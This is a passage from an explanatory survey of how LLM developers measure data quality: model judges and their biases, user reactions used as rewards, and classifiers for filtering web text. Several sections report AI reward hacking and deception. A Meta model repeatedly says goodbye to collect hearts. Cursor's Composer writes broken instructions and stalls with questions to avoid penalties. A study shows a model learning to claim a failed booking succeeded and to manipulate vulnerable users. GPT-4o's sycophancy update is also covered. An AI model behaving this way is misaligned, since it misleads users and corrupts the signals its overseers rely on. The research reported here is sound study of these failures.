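The team rated judges and pairs on one scale, as chess federations rate players. A judge with the same rating as a pair has an even chance of getting it right, and a judge rated 400 points higher has ten-to-one odds of doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959, and the small open model gpt-oss-20b came last with 762. The median pair in which the assistant should have asked for clarification was rated 1525. These ratings imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro would get such a pair right about 92% of the time, and gpt-oss-20b about 1%. Claude Opus 4.7 came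 eleventh, below the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, and four rewritten prompts did not close the gap. Newer models have since replaced most of the leading ones in this test.

Most data pipelines need to score each conversation by itself, which is a different task from comparing two. In a trial with 100 pairs of conversations, Tang and colleagues had the judges grade each conversation separately on a scale of 1 to 10. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversations more than 4 points higher than the flawed ones. For the three weakest judges, the gap was under 1 point, so a developer who used one of them to filter data would let through many flawed conversations.

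People disagree about conversations too. Subasic and colleagues hired professional writers to compose everyday dialogues, then had five annotators compare a model's version of the next turn with the writer's. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for luck, was 0.33:

`kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)`

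Two raters who each call 80% of replies good will agree 68% of the time by chance. If they agree 84% of the time, kappa is 0.5. Model judges did better on the turns where people agreed. On a five-point scale, a judge's agreement with the most common human rating was 0.34 when only two of the five annotators had given that rating and 0.63 when all five had. Developers who test a judge on clear cases can therefore overestimate how good it is. Two experts had agreed completely on all 500 conversations that Shah and colleagues used.

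Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges. On MT-Bench, the judges matched human preferences on 79% to 85% of pairs, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The percentages leave out ties, which probably explains part of the gap. On JudgeBench, where the labels depend on objective correctness, kappas ranged from 0.27 for the weakest judge to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6.

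Li and colleagues graded their models' answers with GPT-4o, which scored 0.31 on JudgeBench. A second judge agreed with 92% of GPT-4o's preferences in their study, but the two judges could both have made the same mistakes.

### What sways a judge

Early model judges were known for preferring long replies, but recent results are mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges still favoured longer replies, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two replies, all five chat models from 2026 switched to the other reply noticeably often. Some of these switches may be justified, since padding makes a reply worse. A judge could also show a correlation near zero because it rewards fuller answers and penalises padded ones,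 and the two effects cancel out.

Model judges can recognize a true answer even when a false one sounds more confident. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving judges two answers for each question, a true one that sounded hesitant and a false one that sounded certain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the true answer 99% of the time, and two open models did so over 92% of the time.

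Invented citations and academic jargon misled the judges far more. When these were added to the false answer, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 79% of the time and Gemma 4 26B 51%, about the same as guessing. A warning in the prompt raised these figures to 91% and 75%. Having the judge review its own verdict helped less. In a typical failure, the judge recognized during its review that the citation was fake and the claim was false, but still found no bias in its verdict.

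Lukassen and colleagues found that citations had the opposite effect. Adding an invented citation to the better reply reduced how often a typical typed decision model chose it from 66% to 41%. Some of Lukassen and colleagues' citations were implausible, whereas Yin and colleagues checked a sample of theirs and found that they read naturally. The results may differ because judges trust citations that look real. Emotional language had a larger effect. When the better reply was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical typed decision model chose it 42% of the time instead of 99%, though the rewriting may also have made the replies less clear.

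Model judges also favour text like their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect, so the judges were mostly reacting to something in the answers. Such comparisons can mislead because the replies from a judge's own family may really be better, a problem that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, controlled for differences between the models and still found that three leading judges were modestly lenient towards their own families.

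The effect in RankJudge was large. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead of GPT-5.5, Claude rose from eleventh place to third among the judges and GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh, while the order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. Developers often use their own model to grade replies that it wrote, as Meta did with Llama 3, and the scores will then tend to favour what the model already does.

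### Fluent replies with wrong facts

Suppose an assistant gives a clear, well-organised answer about a rare drug, but the dose is ten times too high. Under the rubric of Singh and colleagues, a reply with an error that makes it unusable scores 1. The judge can apply that rule only if it knows the right dose. Otherwise, the reply looks like an 8. If one model both wrote and graded the reply, the same gap in its knowledge could cause the mistake and keep the model from catching it.

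Adding more judges may not help, because averaging reduces the errors that judges make independently but not the ones they share. Lukassen and colleagues found that nearly the same prompts changed the verdicts of typed decision models and chat models, with a correlation of 0.95.

Having a source to check against helps judges a great deal. In RankJudge, invented answers were among the easiest flaws to catch, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the document each conversation was based on. For maths and code, developers can often replace the judge with a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests.

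Most advice about medicine or law needs an expert to grade it. At five minutes per conversation, grading a million conversations would take about 83,000 hours, so it is more practical to have experts grade a small set and use it to test the model judge. Shah and colleagues used their 500 conversations this way. Their experts were scientists and engineers with long experience of conversational AI, who can tell whether a reply sounds natural but not whether a drug dose is right.

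## Using users' reactions as a measure of quality

Users can sometimes judge a reply better than an expert or a model judge can. A programmer who runs the suggested code soon finds out whether it works, and only the person who asked for a wedding speech knows whether it sounds like them. Users also react to far more replies than paid reviewers could read. But they rarely explain their reactions, and most reactions have more than one possible cause.

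| Reaction | Usual label or reward | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or heart | Positive | The user liked the tone |
| Thumbs down | Negative | The assistant rightly refused a request |
| Rephrased request | Negative | The first request was unclear |
| Correction | Negative, and a guide to a better reply | The user is wrong |
| Thanks | Positive | The user is saying goodbye |
| Abandoned chat | Often none | The user got the answer, or gave up |
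| Accepted code | Positive | The user plans to rewrite it |
| Rejected code | Negative | The user was busy typing something else |

### How often users react

Users rarely rate messages deliberately. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that users of Meta AI put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. Follow-up messages are much more common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat-1M. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 27% returned to an earlier request with a comment or an extra detail, 5% repeated an earlier request without adding anything, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

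Other counts are lower. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a different model to sort 10,000 WildChat follow-ups and found that 17% were negative, 1% were positive and 82% expressed no clear opinion. In the Meta team's count, comments and extra details make up about 36% of follow-ups, probably because that category includes users who are only refining a request.

Sorting users' messages by whether they contain feedback is also unreliable. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations by hand. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

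### From a reaction to a reward

A heart is easy to turn into a label, with 1 if the user left one and 0 if not. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million labelled replies to predict the probability of a heart. Because hearts are rare, the researchers selected the replies so that 10% had one. A reply with a heart therefore counted about 111 times as much, relative to one without, as it would have in a random sample.

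Follow-up messages need an extra step. Peng and colleagues had a model rate the user's apparent satisfaction from 1 to 4, where 1 is an outright rejection, 2 a correction, 3 an engaged follow-up and 4 clear satisfaction. They dropped messages that gave no clear sign, which left 186,000 examples. Their reward model estimates the chance that a reply would score above each level, then adds these up:

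`reward = 1 + P(score > 1) + P(score > 2) + P(score > 3)`

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6.

Users also complain when an assistant is right to refuse a request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data. Without this correction, their smaller reward model preferred a refusal over a harmful answer in 29% of test cases instead of 90%. When the request was harmless, it preferred the helpful answer in 97% of cases instead of 72%, so training on the uncorrected complaints had evidently made it score refusals lower in general.

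Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a satisfaction score. Their software calculates how likely the model is to write each token of a reply, first normally and then with the user's next message added to the prompt:

`token reward = ln(p with the next message / p without it)`

Suppose a user asks for a plain yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the token after "YES" from 0.5 to 0.1, that token gets a reward of -1.6, and training makes it less likely. So each token has its own weight, which can be negative.

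The team trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges the answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard prompts, mostly maths and coding. The method needs a follow-up message from the user, so the team left out about 6,000 other conversations that ended after one reply.

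### Learning from what users say next

Jin and colleagues used the text of users' comments to produce better replies. When a user commented on a reply, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote it in light of the comment. The team then used preference tuning to train the same model to favour the rewrite over the original. They also summarised each user's preferences from past conversations and included the summary in training, so that the model could learn, for example, that one user likes statistics and another likes analogies.

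Many requests get no comment. For each of these requests, the team had the model write 64 replies. A reward model, given the user's summary, then picked the best and the worst for preference tuning.

The team tested the models on held-out conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's original replies and judged which the user would prefer.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Wins against the original reply |
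|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5% |
| New replies written without the user's comment | 46.3% |
| Rewrites that used the comment | 52.0% |
| Reward model without the user's summary | 47.9% |
| Reward model with the summary | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement did not depend on users' comments. Training on new replies written without them gained 13.8 points, and using the comments added another 5.7. On AlpacaEval, the comments made almost no difference, with scores of 35.2 and 34.7. In a human study, 10 participants preferred the model trained on rewrites to the original Llama model 73% of the time, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the comments from that of the rest of the training.

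Filtering mattered more. The team discarded rewrites that the reward model scored below the original reply, along with other low-quality examples. The rewrites improved the score by more than 20 points with these filters, but by only 2.5 without them. Training on a few conversations from each of 1,268 users also produced a better model than training on the same amount of data from 10 users.

Jin and colleagues also had simulated users point out errors in solutions to maths problems without giving the right answer. Training on the corrected solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. However, the simulated users took the location of each error from human-checked data, so they were much more reliable than ordinary users.

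Liu and colleagues got worse results from real comments. They took WildChat requests whose original replies had drawn a complaint, had GPT-4o-mini write new replies with or without seeing the complaint, and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new replies. Including the complaint raised scores on MT-Bench's short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86 for Vicuna and from 5.77 to 6.32 for Mistral. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it lowered them from 28.0 to 23.4 for Vicuna and from 51.7 to 31.8 for Mistral.

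Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions being vegan. A vegan recipe is a better answer for that person, but a model trained to give it in reply to the first message would learn to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. To check how common this problem is, they used a model to classify users' complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

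Don-Yehiya and colleagues nevertheless argue that feedback is useful and that model judges often miss the benefit. They took good answers to hard questions and introduced errors, such as removing the condition from a database command so that it deletes every user instead of only inactive ones. Qwen3-8B fixed 78% of the damaged answers with feedback and 43% without. The larger Gemini 3 Flash fixed 96% with feedback and 86% without.

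The team picked out the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the error. A judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred that version 81% of the time for Qwen's answers but only 55% for Gemini's. With complaints from real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. For those conversations, however, the automatic check of whether a reply had fixed the problem agreed poorly with people (a kappa of 0.24). The judge could call a tie, so the remaining cases may include ties as well as preferences for the worse answer.

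This is a fair objection to Liu and colleagues, who relied on a reward model and a model judge. But the feedback on the damaged answers was correct by design, so the experiment shows that a correct complaint helps a model revise an answer, not that users' complaints are usually correct or that training on them works. The small gain that Jin and colleagues got without filtering suggests that many comments in WildChat are poor training material.

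### Rewarding hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues tested the effect of adding predicted hearts to the reward for a real product. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and setting the weight on predicted hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then ran an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random, with at least a million prompts per version.

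Giving hearts a weight of 0.1 increased them by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%, from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages. But the model's average helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. Replies became more cheerful, and at both weights they ended with a question about half as often as they did with no weight on hearts.

The share of replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.0% with the lower weight and 2.8% with the higher one. Users often leave a heart at the end of a chat, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. In one chat, the most heavily trained version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

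Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted which users would stay. New users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a product probably leave more hearts and come back more often.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's background instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

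OpenAI published two explanations. In the earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

OpenAI published its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including changes to memory, data freshness and the use of feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its "primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift.

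An extra reward can have this effect even if the main reward stays the same. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and the thumbs-up score has a weight of 0.2, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.90 to 0.78. If both have a weight of 1, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.5 to 1.3.

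OpenAI was cautious about how much of the sycophancy it attributed to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not publish how it weighted the reward signals, say what the primary signal was, or report a test of the same update without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that reward.

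The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a more definite explanation. It reports that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

OpenAI's tests before release had not caught the problem. The model did well on automatic tests, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, users liked the new version and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back to it daily. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called "the wrong call". The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so users' approval helped both to train the model and to get it released. Such tests are unlikely to reveal that a model has become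 too eager for approval.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back models over problems with their behaviour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the version it had restored was also too sycophantic. Some users remained attached to GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) reported that users protested when OpenAI prepared to retire it in February 2026, partly because they found its replacement cold.

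### Accepted and rejected code

Cursor, a code editor, trains its models on what programmers do with the code they suggest. Its Tab model predicts the next edit, and the user presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is `p`, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

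`0.75 * p - 0.25 * (1 - p) = p - 0.25`

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on edits elsewhere in the code. The company releases an updated model and collects new reactions to it within about two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 times 1.28 is 1.01), so the benefit was mainly fewer interruptions.

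Cursor doesn't say exactly when a suggestion counts as rejected. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar experiment with the open-source tool Continue, which records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. Under that rule, a programmer who takes longer than that to read the suggestion counts as rejecting it.

Cursor uses a similar approach for Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

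Composer also learned ways around the reward. It has to write instructions in a fixed format to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first threw away examples with badly formatted instructions. That gave those examples a weight of zero, so when the model was likely to fail a task, it could avoid a penalty by writing a broken instruction. Cursor fixed this by counting broken instructions as failures.

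In another case, Composer put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

### When reactions track quality

Users' reactions track quality when users can check the result before they react and will suffer the consequences if it is bad. Programmers can run code, and they have a reason to remove it if it fails. Whether an edit stays in the code is therefore better evidence of its quality than whether the user accepted it when it was first suggested. But an edit with a security flaw that nobody notices can stay in the code for years and be counted as a success.

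When users can't see a fault, or its consequences come later, their reactions depend mainly on how pleasing the reply is. In two experiments with 1,604 people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic replies as higher quality and trusted the model more, even though the replies made them less inclined to act considerately towards others.

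*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, found that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. It also notes that its estimates of harm may miss people who regretted taking the chatbot's advice, because they may never have gone back to the chat to say so.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users rated the assistant badly when it admitted the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

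In another scenario, users talked about personal problems, and a few gave high ratings when the assistant encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to identify them from their background information and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else normally. Using a model judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

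## Classifiers trained on examples of good text

Most pretraining text comes from web pages, which have no user ratings and are far too numerous for a model to judge. FineWeb, a public collection of English web text, contains 15 trillion tokens. A language model needs roughly two calculations per parameter to read a token and six to train on one. A 70-billion-parameter judge that read all of FineWeb once would use about eight times as much computing as pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 5.9 trillion tokens, the most the Olmo 3 team used.

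Developers have a large model grade a sample of documents, then train a quality classifier to predict the grades it would give the rest. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Llama 3 70B rated sample pages for educational value, typically from 0 to 5. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reports that the classifier trained on these ratings has 110 million parameters. Llama 3 70B has more than 600 times as many.

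The same approach works on single lines, so a developer can delete a copyright notice but keep the article above it. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label the lines of 20,000 pages, then used a small classifier trained on those labels to label 10 billion tokens. GPT-2 models trained on the cleaned text scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, even with up to 25% less data.

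### From a trusted collection to a filter

Another kind of classifier learns from a collection of text that the developer trusts, rather than from grades. Nait Saada and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, describe the usual steps. Software turns each document in this good set, and each of an equal number of ordinary web pages, into a list of numbers (384 in their experiments), as in Meta's search for near-duplicates. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, then learns to tell the two groups apart. It gives any new page a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the page is to have come from the good set. The developer scores all the web pages under consideration and keeps the top fraction, such as 10%.

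Early classifiers mostly used Wikipedia articles and books as their examples of good text. For DCLM, a large public dataset from 2024, the developers instead used OpenHermes, a set of model-written exchanges for training assistants, and ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. As a result, their classifier favors web pages that resemble a chatbot's reply or a patient explanation. The conversation datasets UltraChat and WildChat similarly helped define quality for Olmo 3's web text. Conversations can therefore influence what a model learns long before developers fine-tune it on any.

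The choice of good text affects what the model is good at. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared models trained on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu and from DCLM. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored higher on MMLU and school science questions, while those trained on DCLM, which has more conversational text, scored higher on two common-sense tests. A mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM nearly matched FineWeb-Edu on the academic tests.

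### What the score measures

Let `p_good` be how common a certain kind of document is in the good set, and `p_ordinary` how common it is in ordinary web text. If the classifier trains on equal numbers from each, the share of these documents that came from the good set is `p_good` divided by the sum of the two. A perfect classifier would give exactly that share as its score:

`score = p_good / (p_good + p_ordinary)`

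Dividing the top and bottom by `p_ordinary` gives:

`score = r / (r + 1), where r = p_good / p_ordinary`

The score always rises with `r`, so the classifier ranks documents by how much more common they are in the good set than on the web, rather than by how common they are in the good set alone.

| | `p_good` | `p_ordinary` | Ratio `r` | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.95 |
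| Document B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.67 |

Document A might be a worked physics problem, and document B a few paragraphs of general advice. Text like B is five times as common in the good set as text like A, but A scores higher because text like A is rare elsewhere.

The filtered data doesn't reproduce the good set either. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter removes text like B, although the good set contains five times as much of it as text like A. With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps both in the proportions in which they occur on the web, where text like B is 50 times as common as text like A.

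Changing the ratio of good to ordinary pages in the classifier's training data changes the scores but not the ranking. With nine ordinary pages for every good one, A would score 0.69 and B 0.18. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would then drop B instead of keeping it, but a rule that keeps the top 10% of pages would still keep the same ones.

### Better test results, worse predictions

In *The Data-Quality Illusion*, first released in October 2025, Nait Saada and colleagues tested how this ranking affects a model. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens, with several good sets: OpenOrca (model-written answers to instructions), KnowledgePile (informative web pages), OpenHermes combined with ELI5, a set of mathematical web pages, and the questions of ARC-Easy, a school science test. For each good set, they kept different fractions of the web pages and trained 350-million-parameter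 models on 8 billion tokens each, always with enough pages to avoid repeats.

Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, but with the mathematical set as the good set, accuracy fell when the filter became too strict. Stricter filtering also eventually made models worse at predicting the good set, except when that set was ARC-Easy, where predictions kept improving. The strictest filters based on OpenOrca and KnowledgePile left models worse at predicting those sets than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

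The ratio `r` explains how this can happen. A strict filter drops web pages that resemble the more ordinary part of the good set, so in effect it filters the good set too. The team checked this by splitting KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The top groups were also closer in meaning to ARC-Easy, which would explain why test results improved while the average loss got worse.

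Importance sampling, by contrast, tries to select web pages in the same proportions as the good set. With OpenOrca as the good set, models trained on pages selected this way predicted OpenOrca better but did worse on ARC-Easy than models trained on pages the classifier selected. When ARC-Easy was the good set, importance sampling did better on both measures. Imitating the good set seems to work better when that set closely matches the test than when it is a broad collection that includes weaker material.

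Nait Saada and colleagues also report that filtered data can be better to train on than the good set used to filter it. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of web pages, then used those pages as a new good set and filtered the web again to keep the top 1%. A model trained on the top 1% got 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the top 20%. But this good set was a loosely filtered part of the web, so the comparison does not show that filtered web pages are better than carefully written or hand-picked text.

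### A comparison with scrambled text

Training on a cleaner dataset might help a model even with messy text, just as a student who learns from clear lecture notes may cope better with bad notes than a student who has seen only bad ones. To make this idea testable, Nait Saada and colleagues call dataset X better conditioned than dataset Y if a model trained on X predicts Y at least as well as a model trained on Y does. With perfect training and enough data, the model trained on Y would always predict Y at least as well as the model trained on X, so if the model trained on X does better, X must be easier to learn from.

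They first tried text they had damaged on purpose by shuffling the tokens in some documents. Models trained on data with fewer shuffled documents mostly made better predictions, even on data with more of them. The exception was models trained on data with no shuffled documents, presumably because a model that has never seen shuffled text predicts it badly. The pattern held for models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which suggests that developers can find it by testing small models.

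When the team used OpenOrca to divide web pages into bands by classifier score, models trained on the middle bands predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5% itself. The team suggests that the middle bands may be more varied. A high score therefore doesn't mean a page is cleaner in the way that unshuffled text is cleaner than shuffled text.

This definition of quality is demanding, however. A developer who wants a medical assistant would still choose excellent medical articles, even though they may teach a model little about predicting celebrity gossip. The results are better evidence against treating the score as a general measure of quality than against using it to filter text. Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using classifiers mainly to remove bad text from a large collection, rather than to pick out a tiny "golden" part of it.

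### Style, length and leaked test questions

A classifier can use any difference between its two groups of examples, including differences the developer didn't intend. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages, and the Apple team found that its classifier scored short pages higher for that reason. Training on different lengths of OpenOrca text did not fix the problem. The bias disappeared only when the team matched the lengths of the ordinary pages to those of OpenOrca's texts.

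Style can change a score too. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar classifiers rose by more than 0.4. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or less to at least 3, a common threshold for keeping a page. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers tested.

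Some of that increase may be justified, because a rewritten page can be easier to learn from, and other developers have used Wikipedia-style rewriting to improve weak data. But part of the problem came from the grades the classifier had learned to copy. Students who rated 100 of the pages with the same instructions scored them an average of 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B did. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on typical pages is probably smaller.

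Classifiers can also favour copies of the tests that developers use to judge them. In an experiment in *Gaperon* (2025), four classifiers scored test questions alongside ordinary web documents, and DCLM's classifier ranked the questions very high. If a developer kept only the top 5% of pages, a model would be about 20 times as likely to see a question that had leaked onto the web in a given batch of training data. Some of the improvement in test scores after filtering could therefore come from leaked questions.

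### Combining several scores

A single score can't distinguish a well-written page with little information from a badly written page with a lot. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to do so, used GPT-3.5 to compare 250,000 pairs of texts on writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise needed to understand them. A 1.3-billion-parameter model learned to predict these judgements and scored 260 billion tokens. The team then trained models of the same size on 30 billion tokens selected in various ways.

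A model trained only on the documents with the highest educational value averaged 40.2 on ten tests, compared with 45.0 for a random selection. Favoring these documents but still including others raised the average to 46.7. Selecting for writing style in the same way left the average at 45.0, although the resulting model predicted ordinary text better than with any other single criterion.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DataMan*, let a language model suggest the criteria. They asked GPT-4 why particular documents were unusually easy or hard for a model to predict, and its answers led to 13 criteria, including accuracy, coherence and originality, plus an overall score. GPT-4 then rated 35,700 documents, at a cost of $13,858, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained to reproduce its ratings and to assign each document to one of 15 subject areas. The smaller model scored 447 billion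 tokens in pieces of about 1,000 tokens. At the price the team paid per document, using GPT-4 for the same job would have cost about $170 million.

Models trained on text selected with the 13 criteria scored 0.4% to 4.3% higher than one trained on QuRating's best selection. Choosing documents with an overall score of 5 worked best, and beat random selection even when the random selection had 50% more data. GPT-4's ratings agreed with people's over 95% of the time, but the team checked only 20 documents and made agreement easy by choosing ones that were clearly good or clearly bad.

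With many scores, a developer has to decide how much each one should count. Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-rater*, combined 25 scores, including QuRating's four, FineWeb-Edu's, four new ones and simple measures such as word counts:

`combined score = w_1 * score_1 + w_2 * score_2 + ... + w_25 * score_25`

To choose the weights, they drew 256 random sets. They used each set to select data, trained a tiny model on that data and measured the model's loss on held-out text. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the loss from the weights, and used it to search for the weights with the lowest predicted loss. This is similar to Xie's idea of judging a selection process by the models it produces, but it uses loss instead of test scores. The table shows the average accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens.

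| How the training data was selected | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 43.78% |
| Equal weights on all 25 scores | 44.65% |
| FineWeb-Edu's score alone | 45.76% |
| QuRating's educational value alone | 46.16% |
| Learned weights on all 25 scores | 47.01% |

Selecting by educational value alone gave about three-quarters of the total improvement over random selection. Educational value also received the largest learned weight, 5.64%, while writing style received 0.05%. Adding the other scores helped only when the team chose the weights carefully, since equal weights gave a worse result than educational value alone.

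The advantage over random selection was 1.73 points for a 3.3-billion-parameter model and 3.12 points for a 7.2-billion-parameter one, so it persisted in larger models. Calculating the scores took about 1.4 times as much computation as training the smallest model, but only 17% as much as training the 3.3-billion-parameter one. Developers can also reuse the scores.

### Whose writing scores low

A classifier that learns from encyclopedias and textbooks may give low scores to text written differently. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 study by Gururangan and colleagues, who found that filters trained on Wikipedia and a similar collection favoured text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. They also found that filters disproportionately rated non-standard varieties of a language as low quality, according to *Comparing Implicit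 and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026). That paper links the lack of such text in training data to weaker model performance when people write in these varieties.

The most detailed evidence on dialect concerns African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web texts and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream white English. African American Language made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-V2, which is lightly filtered, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. These shares are rough because they come from an automatic detector, and native speakers found no features of the dialect in more than half of the detected texts they checked.

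Two of the three exceptions were filters that used Wikipedia as a source of good examples, so training a filter on formal text doesn't always lead to lower scores for dialect. Most of the filters also rated transcripts of natural conversation above song lyrics and social media posts. Such transcripts are scarce online, and Deas and colleagues think the choice of sources may affect the dialect's share more than the filters do.

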